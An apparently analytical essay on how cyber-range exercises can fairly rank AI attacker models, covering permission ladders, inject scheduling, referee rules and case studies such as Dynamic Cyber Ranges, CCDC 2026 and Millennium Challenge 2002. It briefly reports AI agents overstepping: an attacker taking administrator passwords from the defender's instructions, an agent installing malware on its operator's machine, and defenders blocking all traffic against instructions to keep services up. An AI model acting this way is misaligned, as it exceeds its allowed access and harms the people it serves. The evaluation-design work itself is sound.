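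This is still a gentler limit than a ban, because an analyst with an unusually good reason for isolating the server can accept the penalty. She can also look for a way to stop the intruder that carries a smaller penalty, such as disabling one account. As with a delay, the organisers should set the penalty in advance, perhaps by estimating what an hour without each service would cost a company like the one on the range.

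### How much of the network a defender can reach

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested another kind of limit, the number of machines a defender can change. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on two networks, in 60-minute sessions. The small network had six machines and six flags, and the large one had 30 of each. The defenders ran either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own equipment.

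The researchers first ran the attacker with no defender. They then put one defender on a single chokepoint machine, which the attacker seemed likely to pass through. Next they put a separate defender on every machine, and finally they gave one defender full access to all the machines.

| Defenders' access | Flags captured on the small network | Flags captured on the large network |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
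| One defender at a chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on each machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with access to all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The range of results in the chokepoint row comes from three placements on the large network. The paper's summary gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as 0–55%, but the chokepoint results are higher, at four flags out of six (67%) and 18 to 21 out of 30 (60–70%). The 55% appears to come from a different scenario, in which the attacker took over six machines, compared with 11 when unopposed.

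The chokepoint defenders failed because the attacker could bypass the machines they defended, and better judgement on those machines could not have prevented this. On the small network, the defender secured one of two web servers, and the attacker used the same weakness on the other. On the large network, the defended web server was one of ten with that weakness. Another placement protected a database that the attacker never reached.

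Defenders with wider access stopped every attack, partly by blocking far too much traffic. On the large network they set the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable for staff as well as attackers. Their instructions were to keep services available, but the paper reports no measure of uptime for these sessions. Many of these defences might have done badly under the uptime rule that Balassone and colleagues studied.

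The least and most permissive settings in the table are both poorly suited to comparing attackers. A defender limited to one machine hardly affects the result, while a defender with unlimited access and no reason to preserve services may reduce every attacker's score to zero. Organisers need a setting in between, such as access to a few groups of machines, or access to all of them with a penalty for interrupting services. Practice attackers could help them find a suitable level.

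#### Why the result doesn't carry over to people

AI defenders can use wide access much faster than people can. On the small network, they secured all the machines they could reach within about 15 minutes. The attacker, when unopposed, took 29 minutes to capture its first flag. A person working by hand for five minutes on each of 30 machines would need two and a half hours. Human defenders with full access might therefore have to choose which machines to protect first, and their choice would depend on what they expected the attacker to do.

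Human defenders might also use the power to block everything differently from AI agents. A human analyst knows what happens to a company when its servers go offline, so she might hesitate where an AI agent didn't, or she might panic and block everything too. The experiment had no human defenders, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

The attacker was also easy to detect because its scanning and password guessing set off many alerts, even though it had been instructed to be stealthy. The researchers acknowledged that this probably made the defenders look better at detection than they were. They also gave only one result for each combination of model and access, although they said repeated runs were needed because behaviour varied.

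Even between the two AI models, results for one did not reliably predict results for the other. They did equally well on these networks whenever they had wide access, but only Opus 4.6 held the attacker back in the more complicated company scenario. The smaller model noticed the attacker sooner but never changed the passwords the attacker needed. Four hours in, it locked itself out by disabling password logins without setting up another way to connect.

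The student competition put AI and human defenders in the same event. Anthropic's team, which used up to 32 AI agents, finished seventh out of 11, and the other ten teams had eight students each. But The Star reported that two red-team members attacked the AI team while the rest attacked the students, so the ranking depends partly on who attacked whom. A tester would need results for both kinds of defender against the same attackers, with the same access, before using AI defenders to predict how an attacker would fare against people.

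### A ladder of permissions

Staged permission replaces a fixed limit with a ladder, which might have four levels:

1. Observe the network, search the logs and examine machines.
2. Isolate one machine.
3. Disable accounts or cut off a segment of the network.
4. Shut down core services, such as email or the server that manages everybody's accounts.

The order reflects how much ordinary work each response is likely to interrupt. In its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced, the US standards agency NIST listed potential damage, the need to preserve evidence and the availability of services among the criteria for choosing a containment strategy. These criteria support weighing a stronger response against its side effects, but they don't prescribe these four levels or the order in which a range should unlock them.

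Organisers should sort responses by their effects, not by the command a defender types. Isolating an ordinary workstation belongs on level 2, while isolating the file server that half the company uses belongs on level 4, even though both actions isolate a single machine. Sorting by effect also lets a referee place responses that the organisers didn't foresee. For example, a referee can see that changing the payroll database password may lock out one application and put it on level 3.

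Cyber Red/Blue used a form of staged permission in which players could change the available responses by raising the company's threat level. They could do this without waiting for a set time or convincing a referee. This leaves the decision to the defenders, but cautious and bold teams may have very different options at the same point in the attack. If raising the level has no drawback, a bold team can do it immediately, and the staging has no effect.

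### Clock, evidence or referee

Whether a level opens at a fixed time, on evidence or with a referee's approval can change which attacker looks more dangerous.

In an invented example, a noisy attacker and a quiet attacker each need 90 minutes to reach the payroll database. Both depend on the backup account, and the team can stop them only by disabling it, which is a level 3 response. The team understands what the noisy attacker is doing by minute 25, but doesn't understand the quiet one until minute 60. Under free play, the team disables the account as soon as it understands the attack, so the quiet attacker lasts 35 minutes longer.

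With *release by clock*, level 3 opens at minute 60. By then the team has been watching the noisy attacker for 35 minutes and has only just understood the quiet one. The team stops both at minute 60, so the quiet attacker gets no credit for its stealth.

With *release by evidence*, level 3 opens when the team can show signs of intrusion on two machines. The noisy attacker leaves its second sign at minute 35, and the team stops it then. The quiet attacker would not leave a second sign until minute 95, five minutes after entering the payroll database.

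With *release by referee*, the team explains what it has found and the referee answers ten minutes later. If the referee accepts both explanations, the team stops the noisy attacker at minute 35 and the quiet one at minute 70.

| How level 3 opens | Noisy attacker | Quiet attacker | Extra time for the quiet attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | Stopped at minute 25 | Stopped at minute 60 | 35 minutes |
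| By clock | Stopped at minute 60 | Stopped at minute 60 | None |
| By evidence | Stopped at minute 35 | Succeeds at minute 90 | 55 minutes |
| By referee | Stopped at minute 35 | Stopped at minute 70 | 35 minutes |

Releasing permissions only when the team has evidence gives a quiet attacker extra time in two ways. The team takes longer to understand what the attacker is doing, and then must wait longer for proof. It waits ten minutes for proof against the noisy attacker and would wait 35 against the quiet one.

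Real companies may also reward stealth twice, since a manager may refuse to disable an important account on a hunch. A tester who wants to warn such companies could reasonably keep the rule. The rule is a problem for a ranking because the size of the second reward depends on what the organisers accept as proof. If they had accepted one sign, the team could have stopped the quiet attacker at minute 60.

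Release by clock has the opposite bias and favours fast attackers. Suppose the noisy attacker needs only 50 minutes to reach the database. With release by clock, it succeeds ten minutes before level 3 opens, while the team stops the quiet attacker at minute 60. With release by evidence, the team stops the noisy attacker at minute 35 and the quiet one succeeds. Which attacker ranks higher therefore depends on the release rule. Like an enforced delay, a clock also reduces the effect of how quickly the team understood the attack.

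Combining the two would limit both effects. If level 3 opens as soon as the team has its evidence, or at minute 60 at the latest, the team stops the noisy attacker at minute 35 regardless of its speed, and the quiet attacker at minute 60. Stealth still gives the quiet attacker 25 extra minutes, but it can't delay level 3 any further.

#### Keeping the referee consistent

A referee can weigh an unusual argument that no evidence rule covers. For example, an analyst may have only one odd login to show but reason well from knowing that backups run at night. A sensible referee might approve her request, even though a rule requiring signs on two machines would not allow it.

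Referees differ, however, in how much proof they demand, and a referee whose standard changes from day to day adds noise. The organisers can reduce this by giving each team the same referee for both attackers, so that a generally strict referee affects both results. The referee should answer after the same interval every time, without knowing which attacker is in the network. The referee should also see only what the team has found. If the control team's view of the attack influences the answer, the defenders can infer from an approval that their suspicion was right.

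The attacker must not learn the rules either. In one session in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the AI attacker found the defender's instructions on a machine they shared and took the administrator passwords from them. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. An attacker that found a permission rule this way could deliberately leave traces on only one machine at a time.

The organisers can run the earlier probe test at each level, whichever release rule they choose. A team on level 1 can't isolate anything, so the organisers should also record the actions it requests as evidence of its judgement.

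### Standoff: watching for eight hours

Standoff already separates watching from responding. Under the 2023 rules, a defender's main job is to detect and investigate incidents. Teams can also join a response mode, where they may isolate machines, block traffic and redirect requests for network addresses. Even then, they may not completely block other teams' resources or do anything that would disrupt the exercise. In effect, defenders have either level 1 powers or some stronger ones, and they don't switch between the two during the session.

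According to Positive Technologies' *Five products, one goal* (2025), teams at Standoff 16 in October 2025 were to defend three simulated industries in monitoring mode and two in response mode. All the defenders could use a common set of the company's products, and those in response mode also got its tool for acting directly on individual machines. Withholding that tool is a practical way to limit what teams in monitoring mode can do, but a firewall can also block traffic, so the organisers still need a rule about how teams use the other products.

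This arrangement nearly compares two levels of authority, but the industries differed and more than one team could defend each. If attackers did worse against the industries in response mode, the cause might be the defenders' extra powers or differences between the networks or teams. A cleaner test would give the same teams copies of one network and switch the mode at random.

In October 2026, Positive Technologies ran a one-day exercise in which company security teams spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and AI agents. The teams had to reconstruct each attack from entry point to final target (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*). Antipov describes investigation but doesn't mention containment, so the exercise seems closest to level 1.

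Observe-only tests make attackers considerably easier to compare. Because defenders can't affect the attack, the organisers can record it once and show the same recording to twenty teams. The average time teams take to notice the attack is then a fairly clean measure of how well that run stayed hidden. The organisers would still need several recordings of each attacker, since another run might be noisier. But an observe-only test can't show whether the attacker could recover after losing an account, or whether acting on the analyst's guess about the payroll database would have stopped it.

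The scoring in October would complicate such a measure. The organisers gave more weight to complete evidence when personal data leaked, and to speed when equipment was disrupted. NullSec won by preserving the most profit for the simulated business. These priorities make sense for a company, but defenders would have different incentives against an attacker that steals data than against one that stops machinery. To compare the two attackers, the organisers would have to give defenders the same objective in both cases.

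Teams also had to work out whether a person or an AI agent was behind each attack, and the team beCloud won an award for doing this most accurately. This is useful practice for defenders, but in a comparison of AI attackers it would encourage them to look for the habits of a particular model, which could undo the benefit of not telling them which model they face.

An automated system, MaxPatrol O2, investigated the incidents alongside the human teams. The organisers didn't publish comparable scores for the system, so Antipov concluded that a direct comparison was impossible. Such a comparison could have helped to show how automated and human defenders perform when neither can do more than investigate.

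The planned Standoff Defend range will let an expert step in when an AI attacker makes a mistake that would stop the exercise. In an earlier trial with four attacking agents, some got stuck or needed correction from an operator, according to Antipov. This help makes sense for training, because a team learns little from an opponent that has stopped. In a ranking, weaker attackers would get more help than stronger ones, so a tester should either ban such help or end the attacker's scored run when the expert steps in.

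### ARTEMIS: noticed and let through

A test on a live network may prevent the network's staff from using their real authority. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ten human professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Participants reported the weaknesses they found, and the researchers scored each one by its seriousness and technical difficulty. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own multi-agent system, came second overall and outscored nine of the ten people.

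The university's defences included host firewalls and, on its more sensitive systems, intrusion detection. But its IT staff knew about the test, and they manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been blocked. Lin and colleagues listed this as a limitation, saying the study lacked authentic defensive conditions.

For the purposes of the test, the staff stayed on level 1 of the ladder. They could see the suspicious activity but let the flagged actions go ahead, and one of them monitored the network for problems throughout the AI runs. A member of the research team also watched each AI agent and could stop it by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. These controls were meant to protect the university from accidents, and nobody needed to use them.

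The ranking therefore measures how well participants found weaknesses when being noticed didn't stop them. The lack of blocking may have helped some more than others. When ARTEMIS saw something interesting in a scan, it immediately started another agent to investigate, with up to eight working at once, while people tended to follow one lead at a time. If parallel work sets off more alerts, a defence that blocked flagged actions would have hindered ARTEMIS more than a careful person. The approvals might also have slightly slowed participants who set off many alerts, if they had to wait for approval.

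A similar study could recover some of the missing information without putting a live network at risk. Whenever the staff would have blocked an action, they would record the action, the time and the response they would have chosen, then approve the action as before. The researchers could use the log to see how far each participant had got before the first action the staff would have blocked. Later entries would be less informative, because an attacker that had lost its access might have slowed down, switched to another account or given up.

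## Scheduled injects: fixed events in an otherwise free session

Two teams with the same tools and authority can still face very different workloads. One analyst may only have to watch for intruders, while another also has to deal with broken email, an angry manager and an employee reporting a strange login, all within half an hour. Organisers can reduce this difference by preparing such events, called injects, beforehand and releasing them in every session according to the same rule. The defenders decide how to deal with each one, or whether to ignore it.

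Unfortunately, an inject can be identical in every session and still help the defenders against one attacker more than against another.

### The event list and the control team

*Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014), a manual from the US research organisation MITRE, describes how exercise organisers plan injects. Their main document is the master scenario event list, which lists the injects in order, with the time of each and the reaction the organisers expect. The manual divides the control team's work between a group that releases the injects and a group that referees and observes.

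The manual covers three types of exercise:

| Type | What happens | Planning | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top | Players discuss hypothetical events that the organisers hand them on paper | 1–2 months | 1–3 days |
| Hybrid | Paper events, plus some real scans, probes or fake emails | 3–6 months | 3–5 days |
| Full live | Real attacks, with paper events only where necessary | 6–12 months | 7–14 days |

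A test of an AI attacker is closest to the full live type. Even in that type, Kick's planners choose the red team's targets and put its attacks on the event list. His sample injects include a phishing email, a network scan and an unauthorised laptop. An AI attacker chooses its own targets and timing, so the organisers can schedule only the events around the attack, such as the manager's phone call.

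Much of Kick's method still applies. He advises spacing injects out so that defenders have time to react, and planning more than one way to deliver the important ones. Observers use a form for each inject to record when it started and finished and whether the response was complete, partly complete or incomplete.

Two observers could easily disagree about what counts as "partly complete". In their MIT Lincoln Laboratory guidance, *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, Hwang and Bush (2015) recommend checking that a measure comes out the same whoever calculates it. They also advise organisers to define the objectives before designing the rest of the assessment, though they accept that measures may change as the work matures. Changing measures is sensible for a product under development, but a tester comparing this year's AI attacker with last year's would have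 to apply any new measure to both sets of logs.

### Four uses of an inject

Some injects only add *workload*. *R-EACTR* (Dobson, Podnar and colleagues, 2017), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes Cyber Forge 11, a 2016 exercise for a 21-member US Army team. At 15:00 on the second day, the team had to brief the simulated owner of the network it was defending. The organisers wanted the team to feel realistic pressure as it rushed to prepare the briefing. In the payroll example, a manager might ask for a list of everyone with administrator rights, which would take an analyst away from the alerts for 20 minutes.

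Other injects give the defenders a *tip* about the intrusion. In Cyber Forge 11, the control team timed the release of short intelligence reports, or "tippers", to keep the exercise moving. Kick describes a similar device, the "paper card", which tells defenders about an event when the red team's real attack hasn't produced the response the organisers need. A tip gives the defenders something to work on, but it may reveal what a stealthy attacker has hidden. In a test of AI attackers, a paper card would be worse if it credited an attacker with a break-in that never happened.

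An inject can also force a decision. At 11:00, the finance director might say that the company has to pay its staff at noon and ask whether the file server will be available. The analyst then has to choose between leaving a suspicious machine online and delaying everybody's pay. The organisers can compare her choice with those of other teams, but by 11:00 a team facing a noisy attacker will have more evidence than a team facing a quiet one. A difference between their choices may therefore reflect the evidence rather than their judgement.

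Finally, organisers can use an inject to *measure every team at the same point*. At minutes 60 and 120 of every session, the manager might ask which machines the team believes an intruder controls. The organisers can check the answers against the attacker's log to measure how stealthy it was, even if the team never contains the intrusion. The question may prompt a team to look harder, so every team has to get it. A few sessions with no attacker would show how often teams name clean machines.

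An inject can easily tip off the defenders by accident. For example, a routine-sounding request to find out why the file server is slow gives them a tip if the intruder is on that server.

### A tip at minute 60

Suppose attackers A and B are equally skilled. If nobody stopped them, each would reach the payroll database at minute 90, but the defenders would normally find and stop either one at minute 80. A takes over the file server at minute 40 and depends on it from then on. B takes over the email server at minute 50 and never touches the file server.

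At minute 60 of every session, someone playing an employee calls to report that the file server is behaving oddly. Attacker A is on that server, so the defenders go straight to it and isolate it at minute 70. Attacker B is on a different machine, so the defenders spend 20 minutes searching a clean server. This delays them from finding B until minute 100 instead of minute 80, ten minutes after B got the payroll data.

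Two equal attackers now look very different, although every team received the same call at the same minute. Running more sessions wouldn't correct the error, because the call favours B every time. Pairing sessions or balancing their order wouldn't correct it either, because the error doesn't depend on which team is defending or which attacker it faced first.

The organisers can't reliably avoid the problem by choosing a better machine either, because they don't know which route an AI attacker will take, and the route may change between runs.

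### Three possible fixes

The organisers could replace the tip with routine work, release it after a particular action by the attacker, or vary it at random. The table shows what would happen to A and B in each case. The routine task delays the defenders by five minutes, and a correct tip lets them stop the attacker ten minutes after they receive it.

| Inject | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
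| None | Stopped at minute 80 | Stopped at minute 80 |
| Tip about the file server at minute 60 | Stopped at minute 70 | Succeeds at minute 90 |
| Routine task at minute 60 | Stopped at minute 85 | Stopped at minute 85 |
| Tip ten minutes after the attacker takes over a server | Stopped at minute 60 | Stopped at minute 70 |
| Tip at minute 60 about one of four servers, chosen at random | Succeeds in 3 sessions out of 4 | Succeeds in 3 sessions out of 4 |

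#### Routine work

A request for a list of administrators gives no clue to where the intruder is, so it is much fairer to A and B than the tip was. But its timing can still favour one of them. If A copies files noisily between minutes 60 and 80 and B makes most of its noise before minute 40, a request at minute 60 distracts the defenders just when they could have caught A. The organisers can reduce this problem by preparing several schedules with the request at different times and assigning them at random.

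They should also deliver the task through a channel that the attacker can't read. NECCDC, the northeastern regional of the US collegiate competition, posted injects in Google Classroom for its January 2026 qualifier. An attacker that broke into the simulated company's email would not have found the injects there.

#### Release after an attacker's action

Releasing injects at set times can be simple, as the NECCDC qualifier also shows. The welcome inject arrived at 09:30, and play ran from 10:00 to 14:30. Nobody had to know what the attackers were doing to send an inject, and its scheduled arrival revealed nothing about their activity.

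To release a tip after an attacker's action, the organisers must follow the attack closely. Software should do this from the range's records, using an objective trigger such as the first successful login to a second machine. If a person decides when the attacker has made "significant progress", that person's standards affect the result.

In the table, this rule gives both attackers 20 minutes between taking over a server and losing it. It is fair to both routes, but it removes much of the benefit of stealth, because the defenders learn about a silent intruder as quickly as about a clumsy one. B lasts until minute 70 only because it took over a server later, so if the score were the time to containment, B would score ten extra minutes for being slow. The organisers should measure from the trigger instead, or count the steps each attacker completed.

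Some attackers might never set off the trigger. An attacker that can reach the payroll database from the first workstation, for example, will never face the tip, so its result won't be comparable with the others. Defenders who know the rule can also infer from a tip that the intruder has just moved. False tips would make this inference less reliable, but each one would waste the defenders' time.

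#### Several randomised schedules

With four schedules, each naming a different server, a quarter of the tips expose A, a quarter expose B, and the other half send the defenders to a clean machine. Both attackers succeed three times out of four, so the bias is gone, but the result of any one session now depends heavily on luck.

If every team faces both attackers, giving the team the same tip both times makes the comparison less precise, even though it seems fair. When the tip names the file server, A fails and B succeeds, and when it names the email server, the opposite happens. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the difference between the two attackers has a variance of 0.5 when the tip is the same, and 0.33 when each team gets two different tips chosen at random. Using the same tip twice would therefore require 50% more teams, if everything else stayed the same. The defenders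 might also recognise the tip the second time.

An attacker that spreads across three of the four servers would be exposed more often than one that uses a single server. This penalty is reasonable because a real employee is also more likely to notice an intruder who is in more places.

Routine work at several randomised times is probably the best choice for ranking AI attackers. Tips are worth adding if the defenders would otherwise find nothing all day, in which case the organisers should randomise them or tie them to an automatic trigger. This advice rests on an invented example, and real teams might respond differently to a wrong tip. For example, an experienced analyst might give up on the clean file server after two minutes.

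### The 2026 collegiate competition

The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition combines scheduled work with live attack and defence. At the online 2026 final, students administered a simulated commercial network, according to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026). Each of the ten teams had won a regional contest.

Every team in these competitions starts with the same configuration. Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense* lists typical business tasks, such as setting up a new service, looking for weaknesses and documenting security policies. The teams must also keep websites, email and other services running while professional hackers attack them. Under National CCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), separate officials observe and evaluate the teams.

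AI agents took part on both sides in 2026. One of the attackers, writing as Qweary (2026), reported in *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* that a defending team of 30 to 40 Claude agents received the same injects as the students at the western regional in March. Anthropic's AI team then came seventh in the national final.

The attackers in the final were people using AI tools, and some supervised their tools much more closely than others. David Cowen and Evan Anderson had Claude Code organise and carry out attacks on the AI team, and sometimes left it running while they went out for food, according to The Star. They still confined their agents to particular tasks and tried to catch serious mistakes. Another attacker, Dan Borges, found that one of his agents had started installing malicious software on his own machine to see what the software did.

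#### What the ranking can show

The competition ranked only defenders, and its ranking combines several skills. NECCDC, the northeastern regional, awards half the points for keeping services running and half for completing injects, then deducts up to 50% for successful attacks. A team that keeps every service running can therefore score 50% either by completing every inject but taking the maximum deduction, or by keeping every attacker out but ignoring the injects. The national weights may differ, but any total of this kind can hide how well the attackers did.

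The business tasks may also burden people and AI agents very differently. Writing a security policy might occupy one of eight students for an hour, while one of an AI team's 32 agents could draft it in minutes. This difference matters when comparing AI defenders with human ones, but much less when the same human teams face two different AI attackers.

The way the organisers assigned attackers is a bigger obstacle to comparing them. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) reports that some 30 attackers took part, with two to four assigned to each team, and that they rarely attacked other teams. The AI team faced two, the low end of the normal range. In Anthropic's earlier qualifier, the red team had gone easier on Claude. Because each group of attackers mostly attacked one team, a group's good result could mean that it had strong attackers or weak opponents, and the final scores don't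 show which.

The AI tools also changed during the event. Qweary directed a group of AI agents, started a second copy halfway through the first day, and revised the agents' instructions overnight. Several attackers' AI tools refused to attack a simulated water treatment plant. A poor result might therefore reflect a model's safeguards, its operator's instructions or a lack of skill.

The competition shows that AI agents can help break into networks that people are actively defending. Qweary's agents, for example, helped a group of attackers take over machines in a student team's network and keep access to some of them until the end. But we can't tell from it which AI model is the more dangerous attacker, or how any of them would have done without an expert in charge.

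One event came close to a common measurement point. The attackers planted the same malicious software in every team's network and later activated it. Qweary reports that services went down for almost every team, but not for one that had already found and removed the software. This revealed a difference that had built up between the defenders over hours of free play. In a comparison of AI attackers, however, such an event would have the same defect as the tip at minute 60, because the outage would hinder an attacker that depended on those services but might not affect another.

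### Control teams that adjust as they go

An event list keeps sessions comparable only if the control team sticks to it. In training, there are good reasons to change it. Kick, who says that an exercise is not a test or an exam, describes defenders who fail to notice a scan of their network. He suggests that an observer or a red team member might show them how to read the relevant logs, after which the red team tries a similar scan later. The control team in Cyber Forge 11 likewise watched the defenders' screens and changed the event list to suit their strengths and weaknesses.

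Cyber Flag, an annual exercise of US Cyber Command, works similarly. In its seventh year, planners could adjust the intensity of the injects to each team's performance, according to Federal Times. Nineteen teams faced about 100 human attackers in what were effectively 19 small exercises. Rear Admiral David Dermanelian, who directed the command's exercises, said there was no winner or loser and that the aim was to give each team as much training as possible.

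This is a good way to teach but a poor way to compare attackers, because it shrinks the difference between them. When a stealthy attacker makes defenders struggle, the control team eases their workload or gives them a hint. When a clumsy attacker leaves defenders with time to spare, the control team gives them more to do.

Suppose attackers A and B would score 70 and 40 unadjusted, and the control team pulls every score halfway towards 50. A now scores 60 and B scores 45, so the reported lead is 15 points instead of 30. The variance of the difference falls to a quarter, so by the earlier rule the tester needs just as many teams as before. Real controllers would also be inconsistent, which would add noise to the comparison.

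As AI agents join training exercises, testers will probably be more tempted to reuse the exercises as tests. NATO's cyber defence centre brought agents into its Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Logs from such events could be useful, but a tester would need to know every adjustment the control team made.

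### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about a control team's discretion arose from Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in the summer of 2002 that combined live forces with computer simulations. According to the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it involved over 13,500 personnel and was meant to assess new warfighting concepts using real headquarters. A blue team represented the US forces of 2007, and a red team led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played an enemy in the Gulf.

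*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Before the exercise, General Buck Kernan, head of the command that ran it, had described it as free play and said that the red team could win. Van Riper's red team struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives, and sank 19 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier. By Van Riper's account, the attack was over in five or ten minutes. Kernan then had the control team refloat the fleet.

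#### What Van Riper objected to

Van Riper set out his complaints in a report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which became public only in 2024, according to the National Security Archive (2024). He wrote that the control team had counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, and that it had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships the blue team needed to continue.

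Some of the other restrictions involved the event list. The red team asked for two events in which terrorists shot down US aircraft, and the control team approved neither. In one case, it explained that the computer running the blue team's deployment schedule had little spare memory, so nobody could change the schedule. The rules for night fighting changed repeatedly in the first few days, and at one point they let only the blue team start a fight.

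From 29 July, the exercise director gave operational instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. When the blue team could not gather enough troops to attack four islands, the control team had the red forces on two of them surrender. The blue team also could not find the enemy commander in the simulation, so the control team scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

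Van Riper also rated how much each restriction would affect the assessment. He expected the changes to the night rules to have a minimal effect and the poor simulation of the world's media to have a minor one. He rated the effect of the scripting after 29 July as very significant, because the blue commander no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win.

#### The organisers' defence

The Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) records Kernan's answer to the criticism at a briefing in September 2002. He said that Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise when it was mainly an experiment. He said the opposing force could think freely but had to be constrained, because real troops and aircraft were available only at certain times, with the transport aircraft available for 36 hours. If the opposing force had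 used persistent chemical weapons on the landing area, a real commander would have waited for them to clear, but the organisers couldn't wait.

He also said the fleet sank partly because the live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. A real fleet would have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences, because those defences kept attacking civilian traffic. On this account, the red team's success came partly from a fault in the simulation, and refloating the ships was a reasonable correction.

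Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, and some evidence supported him. He said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations, one of the ideas Van Riper most distrusted, needed more work. He did regret using the words "free play".

#### Fixing the fleet and fixing the result

Kernan's case for refloating the fleet is fairly strong. Thousands of people were waiting to take part, and they would have missed most of what they could learn if the event had ended within days. Some of his measures also didn't depend on who won. For instance, he wanted to know whether commanders could plan a raid at short notice, and the organisers could observe that planning even if they set up the situation artificially.

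The later scripting is much harder to defend. Zenko points out that the official report concluded that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a blue team victory. The reasons given for the ban on chemical weapons also varied. Van Riper was first told that using them didn't fit his character. The reason given for a later refusal was that the response to their use would have to be secret, while Kernan said publicly that there wasn't enough time. All three reasons may have been true, but the red team learned of them only when it tried to act.

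Organisers can announce a shortage of aircraft beforehand and apply it to everyone, whereas ordering a surrender because an attack is going badly is a response to the result. The same distinction applies on a cyber range, where a developer testing its own model might be tempted to help the defenders, and a team selling defensive software might be tempted to help them even more.

Organisers can protect a comparison by fixing the event list and release rules before the first session and letting software release the injects. Anyone who has to act in place of the software shouldn't know which attacker is in the network, and neither should the referee who approves stronger responses. Emergencies will still happen, so the control team should log every departure from the plan. The organisers can then use measurements taken before the departure, such as the time to the first alert, and rerun the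 session to get the others.

The organisers also need a rule for early defeats. If the defenders remove an AI attacker ten minutes into an eight-hour session, the organisers can put it back at a position they chose beforehand to use the remaining time, provided that they keep the ten-minute defeat in the results.

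## Whether limits can keep both properties: the argument and a way to test it

Organisers can standardise the clock, the tools, the permissions and the events, and still fail to get a fair comparison of two AI attackers. The case for bounded free play depends on five premises:

1. Limits remove much of the variation that has nothing to do with the attacker.
2. Defenders' remaining choices still respond to the attacker.
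3. Limits don't reverse the ranking of the attackers.
4. Attackers can't profit from knowing the limits.
5. Testers can afford enough sessions.

Limits that don't remove much variation serve no purpose, and if limits stop defenders from responding to the attacker, a script would do the same job for less money. A reversed ranking is worse than either, because the tester gets a consistent but wrong answer. Nobody appears to have tested the first four premises directly with people defending against AI models, so the evidence for them comes from simulations, simple games and automated attack tools.

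### Removing the right variation

Limits probably have a lot of variation to remove. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the fourth CAGE challenge, in which several automated agents defend a simulated company network together. They ran a trained defender called KEEP four times on each of 100 scenarios. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, with training making some more likely than others. These random choices and their consequences accounted for 88.9% of the variance in its scores, and differences between scenarios accounted for the rest.

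A defender with fewer choices doesn't always give steadier results. In the same audit, removing KEEP's random choices, so that it always took the action it rated most probable, raised its average loss from 187 points to 552 and the standard deviation across scenarios from roughly 63 points to 344. Perhaps a defender that always makes the same choice can't get out of a bad situation, although the audit doesn't establish the cause.

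A supporter of bounded free play can reply that this setting fixed KEEP's decisions, while a good limit fixes only the conditions in which people decide. For example, analysts given the same alert software must still decide what an alert means. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the premise to differences in equipment, staffing and workload, some of which cancel anyway when every team faces both attackers. No published experiment appears to have measured how much variation remains among human teams with and without limits.

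### Choices that still respond to the attacker

There is better evidence that people can use their judgement within tight limits. The five people in the Swedish study by Nyberg and colleagues could only shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. They got their information from one dashboard and gave commands through a simple web form. A hand-written program with the same two commands acted on every alert it recognised.

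The researchers charged defenders separately for the machines the attacker controlled and for the ordinary work they interrupted. With simulated office workers on the network, the results were:

| Defender | Attack setting | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | Exploratory | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| People | Exploratory | 1,806 | 1,069 |
| Hand-written program | Guided | 1,479 | 8,046 |
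| People | Guided | 2,141 | 815 |

The five people, who had two commands, did about a tenth as much damage to the company's work as the program did, because they were much better at ignoring false alarms. The Guided attack did more harm against the people than against the program, but the total harm was far lower with the people in both cases.

People with only a few actions to choose from can also learn to anticipate an attacker. Players in Prebot and colleagues' study had four actions. Over seven games, they made more moves that blocked the attacker in advance, and the increase was significant against the direct attacker but not the wandering one. Players who made more of these moves tended to lose fewer points, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

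The existing experiments support the part of the premise about responding to evidence and learning, but they don't show that people can still act in ways the designers didn't foresee. The analyst in the payroll example stopped her intruder partly by changing a database password, which neither of these menus would have let her do. Organisers can leave room for such responses by restricting effects instead of commands, and they can use the probe test to check whether teams still react differently to different attacks.

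### How a limit can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, a fast, noisy attacker reaches the payroll database 30 minutes after the first alert, while a slow, quiet one takes 120 minutes. Ten teams face both. Under free play, they contain the noisy attacker after 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 19, 25, 40 and 55 minutes. The quiet attacker's alerts are harder to interpret, so the same teams, in the same order, need 50, 70, 90, 110, 130, 150, 170, 190, 220 and 260 minutes.

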